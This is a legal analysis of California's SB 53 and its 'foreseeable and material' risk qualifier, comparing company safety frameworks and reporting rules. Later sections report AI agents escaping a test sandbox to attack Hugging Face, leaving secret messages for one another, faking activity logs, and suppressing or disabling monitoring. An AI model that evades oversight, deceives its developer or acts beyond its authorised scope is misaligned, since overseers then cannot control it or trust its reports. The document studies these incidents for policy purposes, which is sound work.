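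Google uses foreseeability to decide what to test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. The company then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm and calls these critical capability levels. Replacing "material" with "severe" still leaves the company to decide where the line falls. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A member of the research group GovAI welcomed the change in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but complained that Google does not explain how a significant weapons risk differs from a severe one.

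| Company | Use of the statutory phrase | How it sorts models | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Repeats it and defines neither word | Three tiers of ability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Included, but with less testing than biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Looks for "foreseeable paths" to severe harm | Critical levels, plus lower tracked levels for some dangers | Included |
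| Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Applies its own tests, such as "plausible" and "net new" | Moderate, high or critical risk before safeguards | Outside its chemical and biological category |
| xAI | Quoted the definition in 2025 but not in 2026 | Benchmarks and risk tiers, with no published limits | Included |

### From a risk to an ability

Meta bases its tests on the disasters it wants to prevent. It starts with an outcome, such as the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people with little skill. It then describes how a small group might bring that about and lists abilities that would help, such as explaining technical research to a non-expert. Its staff test the model for those abilities before adding safeguards. If the model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, Meta adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

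The advantages of this approach are that a company can run the tests before release and its staff do not need to agree on whether the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. It also lets a company be cautious when it is uncertain. For example, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule that out.

A capability test measures what a model can do, while the qualifier concerns the likelihood and severity of a catastrophe. That likelihood depends on how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get access to the model, and how well the safeguards would stop them, as well as the model's capabilities.

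An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose one serious attacker a year tries to make a biological weapon, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. Model A is above a company's capability threshold and would raise that chance to 1 in 100, but the company sells it only to vetted laboratories, so an attacker gets access about once a century. Model B is below the threshold and would raise the chance only to 2 in 1,000, but every attacker can use it.

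- Model A adds 1/100 × (1/100 − 1/1,000) = 0.00009 per year, or about 1 in 11,000.
- Model B adds 1 × (2/1,000 − 1/1,000) = 0.001 per year, or 1 in 1,000.

Model B adds about 11 times as much risk, but the company would examine Model A more closely. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the levels poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to a disaster. Google considers how widely it will release a model, and how often similar harms have happened, only when deciding whether to accept a misuse risk from a model that has reached a level. If a threshold were set too high, the company would therefore miss Model B's risk entirely, even though a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a deadly epidemic would be hard to call immaterial.

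Several frameworks distinguish inherent risk (the risk before safeguards) from residual risk (the risk that remains after them). Meta assigns risk levels based on inherent risk but makes its release decision based on residual risk. The Act does not specify which kind must be material, so a company could find that its model is very dangerous without safeguards, add strong filters, and conclude that the remaining risk is not material.

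### "Plausible" and "net new"

Meta announced the current version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). A risk belongs in that version only if it passes four tests:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a route to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
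- **Net new:** nobody could currently bring about the outcome, as described, with existing tools and no general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects immediately, or nobody could feasibly repair the damage.

Meta's term "plausible" covers only part of what "foreseeable" covers. California courts require only that the general character of a harm be foreseeable, and a company may be able to anticipate a danger years before anyone can simulate it. The test does not replace "material", because a route to disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding would still be plausible in Meta's sense if a company could simulate it.

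The "net new" test resembles the Act's requirement that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, and its effect depends on how Meta describes the outcome. If the outcome is "a group makes a nerve agent", the test would exclude it, because skilled groups can do that without AI. If the outcome is "two amateurs make a nerve agent for $5,000", it might pass the test, because Meta allows the description to include the attacker's identity and the cost. A narrow description therefore brings more dangers into the framework, whereas in a negligence case it usually helps the defendant by making the accident look unforeseeable.

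The companies also measure a model's contribution against different baselines. Meta's baseline is a world without general-purpose AI. For its middle weapons tier, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Google also considers what other public models can do, and reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available.

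Google's comparison fits SB 53 less well than the other two. The Act's exclusion for public information does not apply just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information. A developer could still argue that its own model makes no material contribution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

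The Act has no equivalent of Meta's phrase "instantaneous or irremediable". Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack that corrupts a bank's records and causes $2 billion in losses over several weeks, until engineers restore the records from backups. The attack could meet the Act's damage threshold, but Meta might exclude it from its framework because the harm was gradual and partly repairable. Meta acknowledges that such harms are serious and handles them through other safety processes. SB 53 requires Meta to follow its framework, but not those other processes.

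### Dangers that get less attention

SB 53 names nuclear and radiological weapons alongside chemical and biological ones, but some companies have done much less about the first two. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It explains that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that it cannot fully study the danger because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. In December 2025, xAI also cited controls on nuclear material and concluded that its models "generally pose an acceptable risk".

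The difficulty of obtaining fissile material is a good reason to think that a nuclear attack is unlikely, so it is directly relevant to whether the risk is material. Secrecy is a weaker reason. It may keep useful information out of a model's training data, as xAI argued, but if it also prevents a company from testing for a danger, the company has not shown that the danger is small. OpenAI says it will continue to research nuclear and radiological risks and consult national security officials about how to assess them.

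Loss of control is difficult for a different reason, since nobody knows exactly how it would happen. xAI calls the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Meta writes that many of the resulting harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable", which a defence lawyer could quote in a case about SB 53. Meta still assumes that permanently losing control of a powerful system would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, so it looks for earlier failures, such as a model behaving well only during tests or disabling the software that monitors it.

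OpenAI's framework has a gap for models that only its own staff use. It applies to internal use "in some cases", for risks from a model circumventing oversight. The Act's requirement covers any catastrophic risk from internal use and gives circumvention as one example. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan a chemical attack would seem to fall outside OpenAI's stated scope, though its security rules address insider threats.

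On other risks, the companies go further than California requires. OpenAI, Google and xAI all include harmful manipulation, such as influencing elections, which is a category in the European code but not in SB 53.

### What the framework scores measured

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, looked for similar gaps. They graded 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they scored each company, quoted its framework and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54%.

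The industry was especially weak at analysing and evaluating risk, the part of the study closest to SB 53's qualifier. Even a company that copied every peer's best practice would have scored only 39% on that part, compared with 75% for governance. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

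Most companies also scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They focused on familiar categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and did not describe how they would notice new ones. This matters for foreseeability because a company that tests only for dangers already on its list is unlikely to discover others.

Anthropic's score of 34% is a grade for its written commitments, which a company might exceed or ignore in practice, not a measure of how much of the risk it controlled. The researchers acknowledged that scoring required subjective judgment. They also held a young industry to standards that other industries had developed over decades. They concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for a company's own planning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

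Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since the study appeared in December 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited the five large developers with fuller frameworks, but found that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even when a threshold is clear, people can disagree about what a company must do once a model reaches it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

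The group argued that a "high" cybersecurity rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it released with the model.

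OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

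Nolan asked the California Attorney General's Office about the case, and it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's position is weakest on timing. If the company knew its wording was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons. A clarification in the new model's safety report looks more like an interpretation chosen to fit that model. But an ambiguous promise is harder to enforce, and a court might accept OpenAI's reading if the text reasonably supported it.

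The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised and whether the model was autonomous enough for the promise to apply, so neither side had to show that a cyberattack was foreseeable or material. Capability thresholds can make a framework easier to enforce because an outsider can allege a breach without estimating the chance of a disaster.

That advantage depends on which document contains the promise. OpenAI now identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and uses the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly separates its compliance framework from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it calls voluntary. A company that broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy might not violate the duty to follow its framework, although lying about how it manages catastrophic risk would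 still be illegal.

### Anthropic's published judgments

Anthropic's voluntary policy provides for regular risk reports and for outside experts to review them. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for national legislation would require outside review of every large developer's risk reports. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it, judging whether the report's information and reasoning were adequate and stating any disagreement with its overall risk estimate.

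An evaluator could accept a developer's low risk estimate and reject much of the support for it without contradiction. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe poses little risk, even if no one has shown that its aims are safe. A more capable model might be able to cause one, and the developer would then need much better evidence about its monitoring and the model's aims. Under SB 53, the evaluator's agreement would make it difficult to prove that the estimate was false, but a claim that safeguards kept the risk low would be easier to challenge.

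For biological weapons, Anthropic publishes narrower judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, it described one such threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, it decided to apply stronger protections to its next, most advanced model before settling the difficult question of whether the model's abilities made them necessary.

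Anthropic's 2026 decisions distinguish between known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In November, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold for novel ones.

These decisions make it fairly clear to the public what Anthropic thinks its models can do, but they do not establish whether the risk is material, because they concern ability rather than likelihood. Even the judgment about ability may soon be out of date. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in what a model can do.

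## Why was the Hugging Face attack not a reportable incident?

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. It had not told the agents to attack a real company, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

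California later alleged that about 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The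 spokesperson's statement explains why a threshold exists, but does not identify which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Outsiders can't easily check, because developers send their incident reports to Cal OES and not to the public.

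### The four kinds of incident

| Critical safety incident | Harm required | July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Far too small |
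| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception of the developer by a frontier model to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents, and by its own account it realised it had failed only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the Legislature had left out the words "causing death or bodily injury", OpenAI would almost certainly have had to file a report. Because the law includes those words, an escaped model that steals a million people's records does not trigger the duty to report, although one that breaks a single person's arm does.

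A catastrophic risk materialises when the event it concerns takes place, and that event is a disaster on the scale set by the statute. The attack therefore did not partly materialise a catastrophic risk, even if it could be seen as a small version of the cyberattacks in SB 53's definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary that LawAI republished, likewise concludes that three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm and did not apply. It adds that New York and Illinois define these incidents identically, so the same gap exists in all three states.

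Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, in which their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, which the injury requirement also helps to explain.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception category requires no injury, so it was the only one that could realistically have made the attack reportable. It applies only when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

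Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means to solve their task. An independent report by the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research partly answered that question in late August. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

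A faked log is good evidence of deception, because a model's supervisors rely on its logs to learn what it did. It would still matter whether the agents faked the logs to escape monitoring or for another reason, such as to get a better score. Snow gave his view of the threshold before this evidence came out.

Sources also disagree about the exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the law's wording better. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company. The exclusion also applies only to the deception category, so a model that escaped during a test and injured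 someone would still trigger a report.

Arnold and Llerena thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest element to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of the scale of disaster the statute describes. They also pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill alone cannot satisfy the element.

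But an attack that does little harm can still reveal a serious risk. In July, hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company without their developer noticing. On the other hand, they had a narrow goal, and Hugging Face stopped them itself. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not reporting in July, but the evidence of faked logs weakens that argument.

A later disclosure could be a clearer test of the category. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If an agent did this by deception during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the remaining dispute would be over whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

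The developer has to answer that question before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena consider this backwards, since reports are meant to give the state information that would help answer the question.

### How much did the qualifier matter?

If "foreseeable and material" were deleted from the definition of catastrophic risk, the categories for model weights and loss of control would not change, because they do not use the term "catastrophic risk". The materialisation category does use it, but the attack would still be far too small to qualify. The deception category would still require deception and a material increase in risk.

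The qualifier could therefore have affected the outcome only in the deception category, and only if the agents' conduct met that category's other requirements. The injury requirement mattered much more, because it was enough by itself to exclude a fairly clear loss of control.

This comparison also supports Wiener's statement to Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Its incident-reporting rule included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and did not require injury or deception. OpenAI could have disputed that the risk increased, so the bill would probably, though not certainly, have covered the attack.

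### A disaster that nobody could foresee

The qualifier could matter more after a real catastrophe. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable, so a disaster that no reasonable developer could have anticipated may not be the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", even if it kills thousands of people. The developer would then have to report it only if it fit one of the other three categories.

They would cover many such disasters. If a model escapes its developer's control in a new way and kills 60 people, the loss-of-control category applies, because it requires a death or bodily injury but not foreseeability. If thieves steal a model's weights and the theft leads to a death, the category for model weights applies.

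Two kinds of disaster could still fall outside the reporting requirement. One is misuse by an ordinary customer. Suppose a customer finds an unforeseeable way to get expert help from a model and makes a chemical weapon that kills 200 people. Nobody stole the weights, the model did what its user asked, and it did not deceive its developer, so only the materialisation category could apply. The developer could argue that it doesn't, because the risk was unforeseeable.

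The other is a disaster that destroys property without injuring anyone. If a model escaped in an unforeseeable way and caused $2 billion in damage to computer systems, the loss-of-control category would not cover it. The deception category might, but only if the model had deceived its developer.

This gap is probably narrow, because courts usually ask only whether the general character of a harm was foreseeable. A court could narrow it further by relying on the Act's instruction to interpret it liberally. A reporting law that exempted the most surprising disasters would be strange, because the state has the most to learn from them. Still, a developer could argue from the text that it need not report an unforeseeable disaster, and it would have a reason to do so. An incident report must state why the event qualifies, so a company reporting a materialised catastrophic risk would be conceding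 that the risk had been foreseeable and material, and victims' lawyers would want to quote that concession.

A developer could also argue that the risk was too small to be material, since even one-in-a-million events occasionally happen. This argument is less convincing after a disaster. Suppose a regulator was 90% confident in the developer's estimate of 1 in a million per year, and gave a 10% chance to a true figure of 1 in 1,000. If the disaster happens within a year, the regulator should now be about 99% sure that the risk was 1 in 1,000, because 0.1 × 0.001 is about 111 times as large as 0.9 × 0.000001. The developer would have to argue that materiality depends on what it reasonably believed beforehand rather than on how large the risk really was.

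### Materiality applied twice

The deception category has a different problem. A catastrophic risk is by definition a material risk, so "materially increased catastrophic risk" means a materially increased material risk. This phrase has at least three possible interpretations. The risk might have to be material both before and after the increase, or only afterwards. Or the drafters might have used "catastrophic risk" loosely to mean the chance of a catastrophe, so that only the increase has to be material.

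Suppose a risk becomes material at 1 in 1,000 per year, and a model's deception leads the developer to revise its estimate of the risk.

| Change in the estimated yearly risk | Material before and after | Material afterwards | Only the increase must be material |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 | No | No | Possibly |
| From 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 | No | Yes | Yes |
| From 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

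Requiring the risk to be material beforehand would be perverse, because a developer that had considered its model safe would not have to report deception that revealed a serious danger, while one that already knew of a serious danger would. Requiring it to be material only afterwards avoids this and still fits the statutory definition, so it is probably the best reading of the text. But the looser interpretation would give the state earlier warnings. In the table's top row, the estimate rises fiftyfold but stays below the assumed threshold, and officials might well want to know about that increase.

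The baseline for "increased" is also unclear. An act of deception usually shows that a model was already more dangerous than its developer thought, not that it has just become more dangerous. The word "demonstrates" suggests that such a discovery should count, and that the natural baseline is the developer's earlier estimate of the risk. A developer that had never made an estimate would have trouble showing that the risk had not increased.

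### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but neither of the claims he named relies on SB 53. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The opening allegations do not mention SB 53.

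The penalties sought also suggest that SB 53 is not the basis of the case. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million. A breach of SB 53 could still support the case, because California courts let a claim about an "unlawful" practice rest on the violation of another statute.

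The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and failed to follow its internal policies. Some of these allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's rules on false statements and published frameworks. But under the laws Bonta chose, he does not have to prove that OpenAI's models posed a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

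The complaint also suggests how many incidents can fall outside SB 53's reporting rules. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI would have had to report only those that injured someone or met the test for deception.

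If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted one violation for each person OpenAI misled. The orders Bonta wants may matter more to the company, because they would require it to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

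OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem since July. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its warnings to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards.

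These steps may influence what a court orders, but they came after the attack, so they do not show that OpenAI was careful beforehand. The argument that every lab has the same problem could even hurt OpenAI, since an industry-wide danger is easier to foresee. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents only after the Hugging Face attack.

### The private lawsuit against five developers

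Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names only that law in its caption, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. As private parties, the plaintiffs could not have sought SB 53's civil penalties.

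The plaintiffs in the suit call five practices unlawful, including deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks and systems that can escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. They can argue that a practice is unfair or a nuisance without satisfying SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, although "catastrophic risks" sounds like a reference to that law.

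Much of their evidence is warnings from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite.

In a case about SB 53, such statements would make it hard for a company to claim that AI catastrophes in general were unforeseeable or unimportant. They would be less useful for showing that a particular model posed a material risk. Amodei's 25% estimate covers everything that might go wrong with AI, including outcomes the Act excludes, and does not distinguish one company's models from another's.

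Neither lawsuit has yet clarified SB 53. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the private case as of 13 November, the day after the groups filed it. Even if the plaintiffs win both cases, the courts may never have to interpret "foreseeable and material".

### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

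The July attack would clearly meet OpenAI's definition, which does not require injury, deception or catastrophic risk. But the definition protects only third parties, so it would not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own systems. It also might not cover an attack that disabled a hospital's equipment without exposing confidential information. The proposal also emphasised monitoring, but a duty to monitor would help the state only if developers had to report what they found.

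*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI software company AI Squared, suspected the proposal might protect OpenAI from competition. He said the added costs could create a "moat" around established companies, but accepted that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not afford to comply. The concern is weaker if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers.

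OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. After the session ended, Mission Local still described the law as having its original reporting limits. Newsom's spokesperson told the news site that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

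## Can a developer define a risk away?

The changes OpenAI requested concerned monitoring, incidents and security, not the definition of catastrophic risk. There are still at least six ways a developer could conclude that a danger falls outside that definition and leave it out of its thresholds, assessments and public statements. We can tell which of them depend on the qualifier by asking which would no longer work if the Act omitted the words "foreseeable and material."

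| How the developer avoids the danger | What makes this possible | Would it still work without the qualifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the risk speculative | "Foreseeable", and sometimes "material" | Mostly not |
| Calls the probability too small | "Material" | No |
| Counts safeguards before judging the risk | "Material", and no rule on when to count safeguards | Only if the safeguards removed the risk completely |
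| Splits the danger into small parts | "Material", and no rule on adding risks together | No |
| Compares the model with rivals' models | "Materially contribute" | Yes |
| Does not assess the danger | No minimum standard for assessments | Yes |

Deleting the qualifier is only a thought experiment. A definition without it would cover one-in-a-trillion risks, and developers could not assess them all.

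### Speculative or improbable

A developer that calls a danger speculative may mean that nobody could have anticipated it. That argument will rarely succeed, because California courts read foreseeability broadly.

The developer may instead mean that the evidence for the danger is weak, which is an argument about materiality. But weak evidence of a large risk does not show that the risk is small. A company that has never tested whether its model could sabotage a power grid has no basis for putting the risk at one in a million rather than one in a thousand.

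A developer with a careful estimate has a better case. If its tests and outside experts put the yearly risk at 1 in 50,000, it can call that immaterial, because the Act doesn't say how large a risk must be to count as material. The qualifier means the Attorney General would have to persuade a court either that the estimate was too low or that a risk of that size is material anyway.

### Shrinking the estimate first

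Safeguards can make a large risk look immaterial. Suppose a model would create a yearly risk of 1 in 500 without filters, and the filters remove 99% of it, leaving 1 in 50,000. The best textual argument for using the lower figure is that the definition concerns the risk from a developer's "deployment", and this developer deploys its model with the filters on.

However, the definition also covers storage, so a company that counts the protection from its filters must also count the ways around them, such as stealing the weights and running the model unfiltered. If the yearly chance of theft is 2% and a stolen copy would create the full unfiltered risk, theft adds 0.02 × 1/500, or 1 in 25,000. That is twice the risk from the filtered model and brings the total to about 1 in 17,000.

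The framework rules provide a stronger objection to counting safeguards when deciding whether a catastrophic risk exists. In AGORA's text, a large frontier developer must describe how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it then applies mitigations "based on the results" of those assessments. This order makes sense only if the developer first assesses the risk without the mitigations. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks". If an effective filter meant that no catastrophic risk existed, these third parties would have nothing to assess.

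Residual risk is a more natural measure for some public statements. A company that writes "the model we sell poses no catastrophic risk" is describing the model with its filters in place. The company might therefore have to assess a danger under its framework even though it could truthfully say that the finished product poses no catastrophic risk.

Splitting a danger into parts has a similar effect. Suppose a model could help with 20 different pathogens, and each creates a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. A developer that considered each pathogen separately might call each risk immaterial, although together they come to about 1 in 1,000 per year. The developer could also make the total look smaller by using a shorter period, since it is only about 1 in 12,000 per month. Similarly, if ten updates each raised the risk by 10%, the developer might call every increase immaterial, although together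 they would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

The harm must arise from "a single incident", which a developer could cite to defend this approach. But that requirement only limits which disasters count, and the probabilities of separate disasters still combine. For example, a city with 20 weak bridges may face a serious risk of a fatal collapse this year, even if each bridge will probably stand.

The definition also refers to biological weapons without dividing them by pathogen, which suggests that a developer should add together the risks from different pathogens. Adding up risks across a company's models is harder to justify, because the definition concerns work on "a frontier model".

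### Rival models and missing assessments

A developer that points to rival models to deny a risk is relying mainly on the words "materially contribute". Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and each argues that its own model contributes nothing because attackers could use the other one. If both arguments succeed, neither company is responsible for a risk that would not exist without their models. Courts faced a similar problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. They generally held that someone who negligently started one fire could not escape liability by blaming the other.

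The exclusion for public information also counts against this comparison, since it doesn't cover information that an attacker could get only from other models. A developer could reply that the exclusion applies only to information, while a model might also contribute by carrying out an attack. The developer's argument would be most persuasive if its model were much weaker than several that had been publicly available to download for years.

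A developer that never assesses a risk never has to decide whether it is material, so it doesn't need any of these arguments about the qualifier. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it conducts a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company has an incentive to skip them or make them less rigorous.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, went further in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that nothing in the law prevents a company from announcing that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That is an overstatement, because a document without any protocols would not count as a framework. But a company might claim that a short annual staff questionnaire is a protocol, and the Act sets no quality standard that would clearly rule this out.

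### Who decides what the words mean?

A developer can choose its capability thresholds, but it cannot change the meaning of a term the Legislature defined. Suppose a company's framework defined catastrophic risk as a yearly risk above 1 in 100. A court could decide that the statutory term also covers a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, and that the framework therefore does not comply with the Act. Judges do not have to accept a regulated company's reading of the statute.

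Under section 5(b), the Act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". Since the Act's main purpose is to inform the public and the government, this clause favours whichever plausible meaning of "material" leads to more disclosure. A court could use it to justify a fairly low probability threshold, or to require a developer to add related risks together.

Liberal construction helps a court choose between plausible readings of the Act, but it does not allow the court to add a numerical threshold or a new duty.

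A developer could also cite other findings, which refer to balancing risks against benefits and to not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It could add that legislators deliberately narrowed the definition in September 2025. Its best argument would be lack of fair warning, because a court may hesitate to penalise a company for misjudging a threshold that no official had stated. The Attorney General could reduce this problem by first bringing an extreme case, such as one against a company that dismissed a yearly risk of 1 in 50.

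Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act also depends on one definition, and recommends interpreting it more in line with the law's purpose. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the article suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. A broad interpretation does little for regulators until a court or an agency adopts it, because a company can follow a narrower one until then.

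Two less prominent clauses weaken developers' incentive to argue for a narrow definition. Section 5(c) preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so a company that persuaded a court that a risk was immaterial under SB 53 could still face a negligence claim if the disaster happened. Section 5(f) overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage "catastrophic risk", so a narrower definition leaves local governments more room to regulate. A developer that prefers one state law to dozens of local ones therefore has a reason not to argue for too narrow a definition.

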